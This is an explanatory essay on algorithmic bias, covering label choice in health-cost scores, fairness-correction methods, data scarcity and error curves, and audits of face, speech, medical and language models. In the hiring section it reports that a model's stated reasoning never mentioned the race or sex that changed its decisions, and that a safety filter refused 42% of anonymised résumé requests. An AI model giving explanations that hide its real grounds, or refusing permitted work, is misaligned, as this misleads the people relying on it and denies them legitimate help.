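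The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those who scored above the 55th. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, and its manufacturer had deliberately left out race.

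Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

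The gap comes from the label, which was the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The algorithm predicted this cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, the average cost was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. If the manufacturer had tested the algorithm against this label, it would have found almost nothing wrong. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Sick people cost less when they cannot get treatment. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, work and child care, and to mistrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

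Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the highest-scoring 3% | That group's share of all costs | That group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
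| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A model that predicted illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group. It was worse at finding expensive patients, but that matters only if the aim is to find them.

Doctors also helped decide who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. If the hospital had filled the same number of places with the patients who had the highest predicted costs, 17.2% would have been Black. If it had chosen those with the worst predicted health, the figure would have been 29.2%. The doctors had therefore corrected only a small part of the bias.

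People often quote a larger increase from the paper's abstract, in which the Black share rises from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation, not from a relabelled model. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the features or the training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

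*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, a review by Coots, Linn and colleagues, gives a similar example from cardiology. Older calculators of heart risk did not predict heart failure, although it is more common among Black Americans. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations do.

A better label can still be imperfect. The number of chronic conditions on a patient's record depends partly on diagnosis, and people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. For their model of diabetes risk, Coots and colleagues used a label that combined self-reported diagnoses with blood test results. With the reports alone, the model would have underestimated the risk in groups with poor access to care. The choice of label also depends on the programme's purpose. Giving places to the sickest patients assumes that they will benefit most.

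Employers can't measure ability directly. They could replace supervisors' ratings with sales figures, for example, but a prejudiced manager may have given women the worst sales territories, and there are no sales figures for the people the company turned away. Developers who can't find a better label have to adjust the model to compensate for the biased one. In *Can Fairness be Automated?*, Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) sort the usual methods by whether they change the data before training, the training itself or the finished model.

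### Reweighing the files

Reweighing changes how much each file counts during training. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, the computer scientists who developed it, give each file the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

where P means the share of all files. The top of the fraction is the share of files that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually has it.

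Suppose the company has files on 50 men and 50 women, and its managers hired 30 of the men and 10 of the women. Half the applicants are women, and the managers hired 40% of all applicants. If sex and hiring were unrelated, hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of the files. They make up only 10%, so each hired woman's file gets a weight of 20/10, or 2.

| | Files | Weight | Weighted total |
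|---|---|---|---|
| Hired women | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Rejected women | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Hired men | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Rejected men | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |

When fitting the model, the computer multiplies each file's squared error by that file's weight. If sex is the only feature, the model gives men a score of 0.6 and women 0.2 without the weights, and gives everyone 0.4 with them.

Reweighing can also correct for proxies. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the managers hired 33% of those from mostly female colleges and 55% of the rest. Weighting the applicants by the same formula makes both rates 45%, so the data no longer gives the model a basis for scoring anyone lower because of their college. The rates come out equal here because the managers discriminated only by sex and ignored colleges.

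Real hiring decisions are rarely so simple. Suppose that 20 of the 50 women had taken a career break and the managers rejected all of them. Reweighing raises the hiring rate of the other 30 women from 33% to 57%, but the rate for women with a career break stays at zero, because no weight can turn a rejection into an offer. The model will recommend more women, but they will resemble the women the managers already favoured.

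The method also assumes that fair managers would have hired the same share of men as of women, and 40 people in all. If fair managers would have hired 30 men and 30 women, the weights make the men's scores too low and don't raise the women's enough.

### Constraints on training

A developer can instead leave the files alone and penalise unequal scores during training. Let *m* and *w* be the average scores of men and women. Instead of minimising the squared misses L(*f*), the computer minimises

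L(*f*) + λ(*m* − *w*)²

where the developer chooses λ, the size of the penalty. For the same 100 files, with sex as the only feature, the gap between the scores works out at 0.4 / (1 + λ/25). It is 0.4 with no penalty and 0.2 when λ is 25, and it approaches zero as λ grows. A strict constraint forbids any gap and gives everyone 0.4, just as reweighing did.

Closing the gap raises the total of squared misses from 20 to 24. Developers call this a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, where accuracy means agreement with the managers' decisions. Suppose the managers judged the men correctly, and the women were just as well suited, so that 30 of each group could do the job. Measured against the truth, the original scores give a total of 32 and the equal scores 28, so the constraint has made the model more accurate. Correct labels would have given everyone a score of 0.6 and reduced the total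 to 24.

The example uses a form of demographic parity. A developer could require equalized odds instead, but a model can meet that condition by reproducing the managers' prejudice exactly. Weerts and colleagues, borrowing terms from Wachter and others, therefore call equalized odds "bias-preserving" and demographic parity "bias-transforming". Researchers have proved that some constraints can undo certain kinds of corruption in the data, but each proof depends on assumptions about how the corruption arose.

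*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* identifies cases where a constraint meant to improve fairness makes some subgroups significantly worse off.

### Separate thresholds

A company that has bought a finished model can't retrain it, but it can change the threshold for recommending an applicant. It might recommend men who score above 0.5 and women who score above 0.3. This is easy to do and the company can set the effect precisely, but it means openly treating applicants differently by sex, which the law may forbid. It also leaves the model's ranking within each group unchanged. If the model gives lower scores to women who took career breaks, a lower threshold will let the company recommend more women, but those who took breaks will still rank too low among them.

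Coots and colleagues illustrate a stronger objection with lung cancer screening, where doctors use a risk model to decide whom to scan. At an estimated risk of 2%, the expected benefit of a scan is about equal to its drawbacks, which include needless biopsies. In data from a national screening trial, 74% of Black participants were above this threshold, compared with 62% of white, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants.

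To scan 62% of every group, doctors would have to lower the threshold to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people and raise it to about 2.6% for Black people. Some Asian and Hispanic people would then have scans likely to do them more harm than good, and some Black people would miss scans they needed. Equalising the share of cancers that doctors miss has a similar effect, because it also requires thresholds well below 2% for Asian and Hispanic people and above 2% for Black people.

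This argument is convincing for lung cancer, where the label is a disease and the groups really differ in risk. It is much less convincing for a hiring model trained on prejudiced decisions. Such a model may give a woman a score of 0.4 and an equally suited man 0.6, and a single threshold would then treat them differently.

### Working out the missing label

If the company knew how its managers had discriminated, it could try to correct its data. Suppose they hired every suited man, only one in three suited women, and no one unsuited. Since they hired 10 women, 30 must have been suited, including 20 of the 40 they rejected. Each rejected woman therefore had an even chance of being suited, so the company can change her label from 0 to 0.5. A model that uses only the applicant's sex will now give women a score of 0.6, the same as men.

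The files would look the same if the managers had instead hired one suited woman in two. In that case, there would be only 20 suited women, the right label for a rejected woman would be 0.25, and the women's score would be 0.4.

In a 2020 article included in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe a disabled borrower who has trouble repaying a loan because employers discriminate against disabled people. Equal opportunity treats the failure to repay as a plain fact about the borrower. Kusner and Loftus would instead use a causal model, which sets out what influences what, to estimate whether the borrower would have repaid without the discrimination.

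They acknowledge that many causal models can fit the same data. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as experiments with profiles that differ only in the name, or the knowledge of people who study the field. They also recommend checking how much the answer changes under different assumptions, and warn that a bad causal model can make discrimination worse. The company would therefore need to find out what share of suitable women its managers turned away. It could get at least a rough figure by having its managers assess matched applications, provided that today's managers judge as the earlier ones did.

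### Are the groups equal beneath the data?

In *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian distinguish the qualities that a decision is supposed to depend on, such as ability, from the data that stand in for them. Suresh and Guttag cite the paper for its account of how the two are related. The paper describes the underlying disagreement, which is between two views of this relationship.

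One view, "what you see is what you get", is that the data describe people more or less accurately. Anyone who believes this should want an accurate model and may reasonably add equalized odds as a constraint. On this view, reweighing would only distort good data. But data can misrepresent one group more than another, as the health-care costs did.

The other view, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so any gap in the data comes from how society produced or measured the data. Reweighing and demographic parity are then natural corrections. The objection is that groups sometimes differ by the time the decision is made, often because of earlier injustice. Black men in the United States have higher rates of lung cancer than men of any other group, which researchers attribute to factors such as access to health care and exposure to carcinogens. Doctors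 who assumed equal risk would leave some of those men undiagnosed.

Some people treat "we're all equal" as an aim, while accepting that it may be false as a description. For example, an employer may decide that applicants should not suffer for having gone to bad schools, and may be willing to pay for training to make up the difference. That is a respectable policy for hiring, but it doesn't help doctors decide which patients need a scan.

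The health-care score shows the danger of choosing a view in advance, because both views were wrong about it. Costs did not show how ill people were, and the groups were not equally ill. Black patients averaged 1.90 active chronic conditions and white patients 1.20. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the biased score automatically put forward, so an auditor who looked only at these percentages might have concluded that the score favoured them. Demographic parity would have cut their share to 11.9% and made the injustice worse. Obermeyer and colleagues avoided this mistake because they had diagnoses and laboratory results, which the algorithm's label did not contain.

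### Instructions to language models

Nobody can relabel all the text on the web, so employers who use a language model to screen applicants need other remedies. The easiest is to tell the model not to discriminate.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. The instructions worked in simple tests with little more than a résumé, where the interview rates of Black and white applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points in four freely downloadable models. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11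 in favour of Black applicants under the same instructions.

Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer just "yes" or "no". Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks also tried deleting Meta's own language about diversity, which could have caused the gaps, but the gaps remained.

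An employer would not have detected this bias by reading the models' reasoning. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. The model never mentioned either as a reason.

A newer test in Japanese also found that instructions had little effect. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models rated applicants with female names 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard names and sex did not meaningfully reduce the gap overall. The standardised gap fell from 0.38 to 0.29 for GPT-4o but rose from 0.07 to 0.13 for Llama 3.3.

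Instructions reduced bias against disabled applicants in 2024 work by Glazko and others, cited by Keita and colleagues. But an employer cannot assume that an instruction that passed a simple test will still work once somebody rewrites the job description.

Hoffstedde and colleagues had more success with software that removed names before the models saw the résumés. This inevitably eliminated nearly all of the difference, because the male and female versions differed only in name. It also led GPT-4o's safety filter to refuse 42% of the requests. Real résumés contain other clues. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges such as Howard over those from Georgetown or Emory.

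### Further training and internal edits

Developers can also train a model further after it has learned from text. In their study of dialect, Hofmann and colleagues found that training on human feedback can remove open prejudice but leave covert prejudice. Hoffstedde and colleagues report Rozado's suggestion that, in hiring tests, this training overcorrected for patterns in the text that favoured men. That would fit the preference for female names in many later models, but the evidence is indirect, because Gao and colleagues compared different models, not the same model before and after the training.

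Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either direction unfair. Some people would defend favouring applicants who had to overcome more to earn the same qualifications, but that defence does not suit these models very well, because no employer chose the preference and its size can depend on which company's careers page is in the prompt.

The most promising results come from changing what happens inside the model. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. Karvonen and Marks took short scenarios that differed in the race or sex of the person described and averaged the model's numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction for race and another for sex.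 Then, while the model was judging résumés, they adjusted its numbers at every layer:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original list of numbers, *u* is the direction, *v*·*u* is the position of *v* along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about white people average −1 along the direction for race and texts about Black people average 3, the edit moves every applicant to 1 and leaves the rest of the information unchanged.

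In the realistic tests, this brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. It also worked when a college was the only clue to race, even though the directions came from scenarios unrelated to the résumés. It lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the four models and by 3.7 points for the smallest, Gemma-3 12B.

Karvonen and Marks report weaker results from Nguyen and Tan, who also edited representations of race in 2025. Nguyen and Tan's edits reduced bias by only about half in two small models and carried over poorly to differently worded prompts. Editing representations requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer who rents a commercial model over the internet cannot do it. Karvonen and Marks's own tests treated race only as Black or white and sex only as male or female, and their prompts usually lacked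 a detailed job description.

The edit also rests on the assumption that two applicants with the same résumé deserve the same answer. If an earlier employer refused to promote a woman, her résumé will show a more junior post, and that will still count against her in the edited model.

Comparing interview rates may not be enough to check whether any of these remedies works. In many companies, the model will summarise each applicant for a person or another model to judge. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million such summaries by four models. Changing the applicant's name left the facts largely the same but somewhat altered the evaluative language, mostly in extreme cases and especially in open-source models. When another model used the summaries to make simulated hiring decisions, some decisions changed in the applicant's favour and others changed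 against them. These changes could cancel out in the average, so an audit that compared only the groups' interview rates might pass a system that had treated individual applicants differently because of their names.

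## Reporting bias: what happens when a group is scarce in the data

A model can fail a minority because few of its training records belong to that group, even if the data are accurate and every past decision was fair. The smile detector in Suresh and Guttag's story failed for this reason.

### How a group goes missing

Often data on a group is missing because nobody collected it. Google's course describes several ways this can happen. In coverage bias, the collector leaves out part of the population. In sampling bias, the collector doesn't choose people at random, and instead takes, for example, the first 200 who answer an email. In non-response bias, the collector asks everyone, but some kinds of people are more likely to refuse.

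Google's example of non-response is a telephone survey in which buyers of a rival product are 80% more likely to refuse than other people. Suppose the same thing happens with a minority that makes up 10% of a town. If 30% of the majority refuse, 54% of the minority do, and the minority gives only 6.8% of the answers, about a third less than its share of the town, even though the list of people to call was fair.

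Data can also include a group's members but miss what happens to them. Medical records have this fault, as the health-care score showed. A person with undiagnosed diabetes, for example, is recorded as healthy. This gap is harder to repair because it depends on the label.

People tend to leave ordinary things unsaid, a habit linguists call reporting bias, and this also distorts the data. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) compared how often various verbs appeared in a very large collection of web text and found that "murdered" was several times as common as "blinked". A program that took these frequencies at face value would infer that people murder each other more often than they blink.

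The habit of leaving out the obvious does not always make a minority scarcer in the data. A newspaper may mention that a pilot is a woman but rarely that a pilot is a man, so women pilots can get more than their share of explicit mentions. The habit probably does more harm to the record of everyday life in small communities, because their members don't bother to write down what all their neighbours know, and the outsiders who write most of the web don't know it.

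Filtering can also make a group scarce after its data has been collected. Developers of language models download a large part of the web and then remove pages they don't want. For a dataset called C4, Google removed every page that contained any word on a list of several hundred obscene or otherwise "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used software to estimate the dialect of the pages. They found that the filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white speakers.

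The developers presumably wanted to remove pornography and abuse. But a word list filters out friendly uses of a word along with insults, and dialects differ in how they use such words. Anyone who looked only at the finished dataset would find little African American English and might assume that little existed on the web.

### How error depends on the number of examples

Irene Chen, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag, computer scientists at MIT, worked out how scarcity turns into unequal error. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, set aside the problem of prejudiced labels and asked why a model might still be wrong more often about one group. They divide each group's expected error into three parts:

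error = noise + model bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make using the same features. If two applicants have identical files and only one is suited to the job, any model must be wrong about one of them. Noise can be higher for one group because the features reveal less about its members, as when a file lists "foreign degree" without a grade.

Model bias, in the statistical sense, is the error that comes from a model too simple to fit the group, however much data it has. Variance is the error that comes from which examples happened to be in the training data. If the company had trained on a different set of files from the same population, it would have got somewhat different predictions, and the difference is larger when there are few files.

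For squared error, the total is the sum of noise, model bias and variance. For predictions that are either right or wrong, some of these terms have a minus sign, because a random change in the model can occasionally turn a wrong prediction into a right one. Either way, the error gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in their noise, model bias and variance.

More examples of the same kind reduce the variance. Chen and colleagues assume that a group's error then follows a curve that researchers have observed for many kinds of model, at least once there is a reasonable amount of data:

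error = *a* × *n*^(−*b*) + *d*

Here *n* is the number of training examples from the group, and *d* is the error from noise and model bias that would remain with unlimited data. *a* sets the size of the error above *d*, and *b* sets how quickly that error shrinks as *n* grows.

In an invented case, *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.05. The error above the floor is then *n* to the power −0.5, which is 1 divided by the square root of *n*. With 10,000 files from the majority, that error is 1/100, or 1%, and the total is 6%. With 400 files from the minority, it is 1/20, or 5%, and the total is 10%.

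Both groups have the same *a*, *b* and *d* in this example, so the minority is no harder to predict than the majority. The gap of 4 percentage points comes entirely from the number of files. It is also hard to close. Halving the part of the minority's error that lies above the floor would take four times as many files, 1,600 instead of 400, and would still leave the minority with an error of 7.5%.

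### Why a proportional sample can still fail

A dataset can mirror the population and still be unfair to a minority. If the minority makes up 400 of every 10,400 people, or 3.8%, the sample above is exactly proportional, but the model is still wrong about the minority far more often. Collecting more data in the same proportions helps only slowly.

| Majority files | Minority files | Majority error | Minority error | Error gap (percentage points) |
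|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 6.0% | 10.0% | 4.0 |
| 20,000 | 800 | 5.7% | 8.5% | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.4 |

In every row, the majority has 25 times as many files as the minority, so the minority's error above the floor is five times the majority's (five is the square root of 25). With a million files this hardly matters, because five times a tiny error is still small, but few employers have that many.

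The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the model learns nothing about the minority from the majority's files. A small group normally benefits from sharing a model with a large one, since a good reference or a relevant qualification probably means much the same for everyone. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate model for each group in preliminary tests, the error rose for both because each model had less data to learn from.

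Sharing does harm where the groups differ. Suppose that applicants in the majority who have a gap in their employment are 10 percentage points less likely to do well in the job. In the minority, a gap usually means national service abroad, and applicants who have one are 10 points more likely to do well. Suppose also that gaps are equally common in both groups, that applicants without a gap do equally well in both, and that nothing in the files shows which group an applicant belongs to. The best single adjustment for a gap is then the average over all 10,400 files:

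(10,000 × (−10) + 400 × 10) / 10,400 = −9.2 points

The model therefore scores minority applicants with a gap about 19 points too low. If the company collects a hundred times as many files in the same proportions, the answer is still −9.2. A large enough proportional sample would have solved the problem in the earlier example, but no proportional sample can solve it here, because the error is not due to chance. The model fits the larger group because that group dominates the total that training minimises.

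Chen and colleagues tested their method on three real datasets and found that scarcity explained some of the gaps much better than others. The simplest case was a model that predicted ratings from the text of book reviews. Its mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. When they extended the learning curves, it appeared that more reviews of books by the less represented sex could remove the gap completely.

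One model used census data on 32,561 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. It missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men, and this gap shrank by 40% as the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. But the fitted curves suggested that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and only 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, that part of the gap is noise, and adding more women with the same features recorded would not remove it.

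The third model predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. Its error was lowest for Hispanic patients, even though they made up 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 70.8%. Its error was highest for patients recorded as "Other", who made up 14.8%. Death rates did not explain the pattern either, since Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but the model's errors for them were very different. For patients with cancer, the error rate ranged from 12% in one ethnic group to 30% in another.

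These results date from 2018 and come from fairly simple models, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of medical AI today. They are still a good reason not to infer a group's error from its share of the data, because a small group can be easier to predict than a large one.

### How a benchmark hides the failure

A benchmark is a standard set of test cases that developers use to compare models. If it has the same mix of people as the training data, the average score will hide the model's errors on the minority, as in the earlier hiring example.

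Reporting results for each group separately would help only if the test includes enough people from each. Suppose the company tests its model on 1,040 new files in the same proportions as the 10,400 training files. Only 40 of them belong to the minority, and if the model's error rate for that group is 10%, it will misjudge about four. Four errors in 40 cases are compatible with a true error rate from about 4% to 23%, so the company couldn't rule out that the model works just as well for the minority as for the majority.

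*Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known demonstration of the problem. It examined three commercial products, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, that classified a person's sex from a photograph. Most of the people in IJB-A, a common benchmark at the time, had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore made their own benchmark, roughly balanced by sex and skin type, from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries.

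The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The first figure is IBM's and the second Megvii's, though people often quote them as if they described one product. IBM's error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.3%, so its own gap was slightly wider. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, but Megvii's was slightly more accurate for darker-skinned men than for lighter-skinned men.

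IBM's results also show how much the choice of benchmark matters. The last row of this table applies the same four error rates to the mix of people in each benchmark.

| | IBM's error | Share of IJB-A | Share of the new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.3% | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 7.1% | 20.2% | 23.3% |
| Darker-skinned men | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 34.7% | 4.4% | 21.3% |
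| Average error with this mix | | 5.1% | 12.1% |

The same product would have appeared more than twice as accurate with the older mix. This calculation leaves out other differences between the benchmarks, such as photo quality, but it shows how a developer could have reported a respectable average without noticing that the product was wrong about one in three darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru could not inspect the companies' training data, so their results do not prove that scarcity was the cause. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested several features of the photographs and found evidence that skin type by itself had very little effect on the result. Scarcity could still be responsible, because faces that are rare in the training data may differ from the common ones in shape as well as colour.

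*Gender Shades* tested systems that guess a person's sex, but it is also often miscited as a study of face recognition, which is the task of deciding who a person is. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) treats the research on the two tasks as separate. The best evidence on recognition comes from NIST.

### Face recognition in NIST's tests

A face recognition algorithm compares two photographs and scores their similarity. If the score is above a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. It can make a false match, by accepting photographs of two different people, or it can miss a true match. NIST tests for both errors with photographs that developers have never had access to.

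In 2019, NIST found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Missed match rates differed much less, often by a factor of less than 3.

The technology has improved a great deal since then. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), one of the scientists who run the tests at NIST, described adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people. Recent algorithms ranked him first even when he searched with a photograph in full profile. But he also reported that false match rates still differ between demographic groups for most of the algorithms that developers submit.

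False match rates can differ greatly between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the results of one algorithm at a threshold meant to allow about 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons. The test compared photographs of different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth. The algorithm made a false match about once in 16,000 comparisons for Polish men aged 20 to 35, about once in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and once in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, which is roughly 220 times the rate for the Polish men.

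NIST chose that algorithm as an illustration, and others perform much more evenly across groups. In a separate test, NIST searched a large gallery for people who were not in it. It set each algorithm's threshold so that searches for Eastern European women would produce a false alarm one time in 500. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women produced false alarms about 200 times as often, or in two searches out of five. With another, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women. Such large differences between algorithms suggest that much of the problem is avoidable.

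Being rare in the gallery has a different effect from being rare in the training data. The gallery in this test contained 94,115 East Asian women and only 10,675 West African women, so an East Asian woman had many more chances to resemble someone in it. NIST therefore also estimates the false match rate for a single comparison. By that measure, the rate for West African women was about 60 times the rate for Eastern European women with one algorithm and about 4 times with another.

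NIST gives a simple example of how the two effects combine. A gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and people produce false matches only with others of their own sex. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men. A woman who is not in the gallery can expect

20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2 false matches

while a man can expect 80,000 × 1/10,000,000, or 0.008. The women have 25 times the men's risk, even though they are the minority in the gallery. The example also answers people who think that an error rate of 1 in 100,000 is too small to worry about.

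In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that different developers had taken the lead in NIST's latest rankings for one-to-one comparison, but that the disparities between groups remained.

The 2025 document says that false match rates vary because developers neither train algorithms on diverse data nor train them to equalise the rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that summarises the tests, says more cautiously that under-representation in the training images can be a cause. NIST tests the algorithms as black boxes and has not measured the link between a group's share of the training data and its error, so its explanation is a well-informed judgement. It fits the fact that the gaps appear even with excellent photographs.

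Missed matches often have another cause, because they depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. A camera with poor lighting will underexpose darker skin, and one at the wrong height will photograph very tall people at an angle. Adding more people from these groups to the training data may make an algorithm more tolerant of bad photographs, but it would not improve the photographs.

Unrepresentative benchmarks can also cause problems after a system is installed. Buyers often use the threshold that the developer recommends, which the developer may have chosen using trials on a different mix of people. If the false match rate is higher among the people the system searches for, the buyer will get more false alarms than expected. A shopper wrongly matched to a list of suspected thieves can face serious consequences. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite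 Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after finding that its system had generated thousands of false matches.

### Speech, medicine and smaller languages

Speech recognition has a similar problem. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from five large American companies on recorded interviews. On average, the systems got 35 of every 100 words wrong for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain it. This suggests that the problem is in the part of the system that handles sound, and a shortage of recordings of Black speakers is a plausible cause.

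Newer systems cover many more kinds of speaker, but their accuracy still depends on the amount of recorded speech. In November 2025 Meta released *Omnilingual ASR*, a system for more than 1,600 languages, hundreds of which no speech recognition system had covered before. It got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the languages. The results were generally worst for languages with very little recorded speech, as expected from the learning curve.

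In medicine, the people missing from the tests are as much of a concern as those missing from the training data. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. The public documents reported a clinical study for 505 of them, but only 145 of those had separate results for men and women, and only 117 had results by age. The other devices may work equally well for everyone, but a doctor can't tell from the documents.

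*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays on five datasets from around the world. Compared with radiologists, the models more often missed disease in groups such as women and Black patients, and even more often in Black women. Scarcity in the training data is one possible explanation. Another is that such models learn from radiologists' reports, so if those reports missed more illness in some groups, the models could have learned to miss it too.

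The gap in data is widest for language models, because a few languages account for most of the text on the web. For *Global PIQA*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2025) asked 335 researchers from 65 countries to write questions by hand in 116 languages and language varieties. Each question tests practical common sense and offers two answers. In the main part of the test, more than half of the questions involve local foods, customs or other details of a particular culture, ordinary knowledge that people seldom write down.

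The leading models did well on average, but their accuracy in some languages with little text was as much as 37 percentage points lower than in the languages where they did best. Guessing would get half the answers right, so the gap could be at most 50 points. A benchmark translated from English would probably have missed part of this failure, because its questions would have been about life in English-speaking countries, even in the other languages.

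## Correcting scarcity: collecting, reweighting and testing by group

When a group is scarce in the data, the obvious remedy is to collect more data about it. In the invented hiring example, the company had 400 files on minority applicants, and its model was wrong about 10% of them. The learning curve shows how that error rate would change with more files.

| Minority files | Minority error |
|---|---|
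| 400 | 10.0% |
| 2,500 | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 6.0% |
| 40,000 | 5.5% |
| Unlimited | 5.0% |

The first 2,100 extra minority files cut the minority's error by three percentage points, but the next 7,500 cut it by only one. Even so, the company should spend its money on minority files first, because another 2,100 majority files would lower the majority's error only from 6.0% to 5.9%. Collecting files at random would also be wasteful. Fewer than 4% of applicants belong to the minority, so the company would need about 54,600 new files to get 2,100 from the minority.

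A company can estimate its curve before it pays for more data. Chen and colleagues did so by training models on smaller samples of the data they already had and extending the trend, but they warn that this makes the floor hard to estimate. Suppose the true floor is 5% and the company trains on 100, 200 and 400 minority files. A curve with a floor of 3% would still fit the results to within a tenth of a percentage point. It would predict an error of 6.4% with 2,500 files, close to the correct 7%, but the errors it predicted for very large collections would be much too low.

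### Getting below the floor

Part of the floor is noise caused by information missing from the files. To reduce it, the company has to record new information. In the earlier example, an application form that asked the reason for a gap in employment would let the model treat national service separately from other gaps. Chen and colleagues suggest finding the kinds of people for whom the error gap is widest and collecting new features about them. For their income model, they propose dividing managerial jobs into finer categories.

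The rest of the floor comes from a model that is too simple. Suppose the model gives a single weight to an applicant's final grade, and some minority applicants studied in a country where 1 is the top mark. The model will score them wrongly however many of their files it is trained on. The company needs a model in which the weight given to a grade can vary by country.

More data on a group may also improve accuracy little because the data on everyone else is already enough to train the model. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied a group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. One model was equally accurate on chest X-rays of older patients whether or not this training data included any. But a model for skin images was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source if it had trained on none of them.

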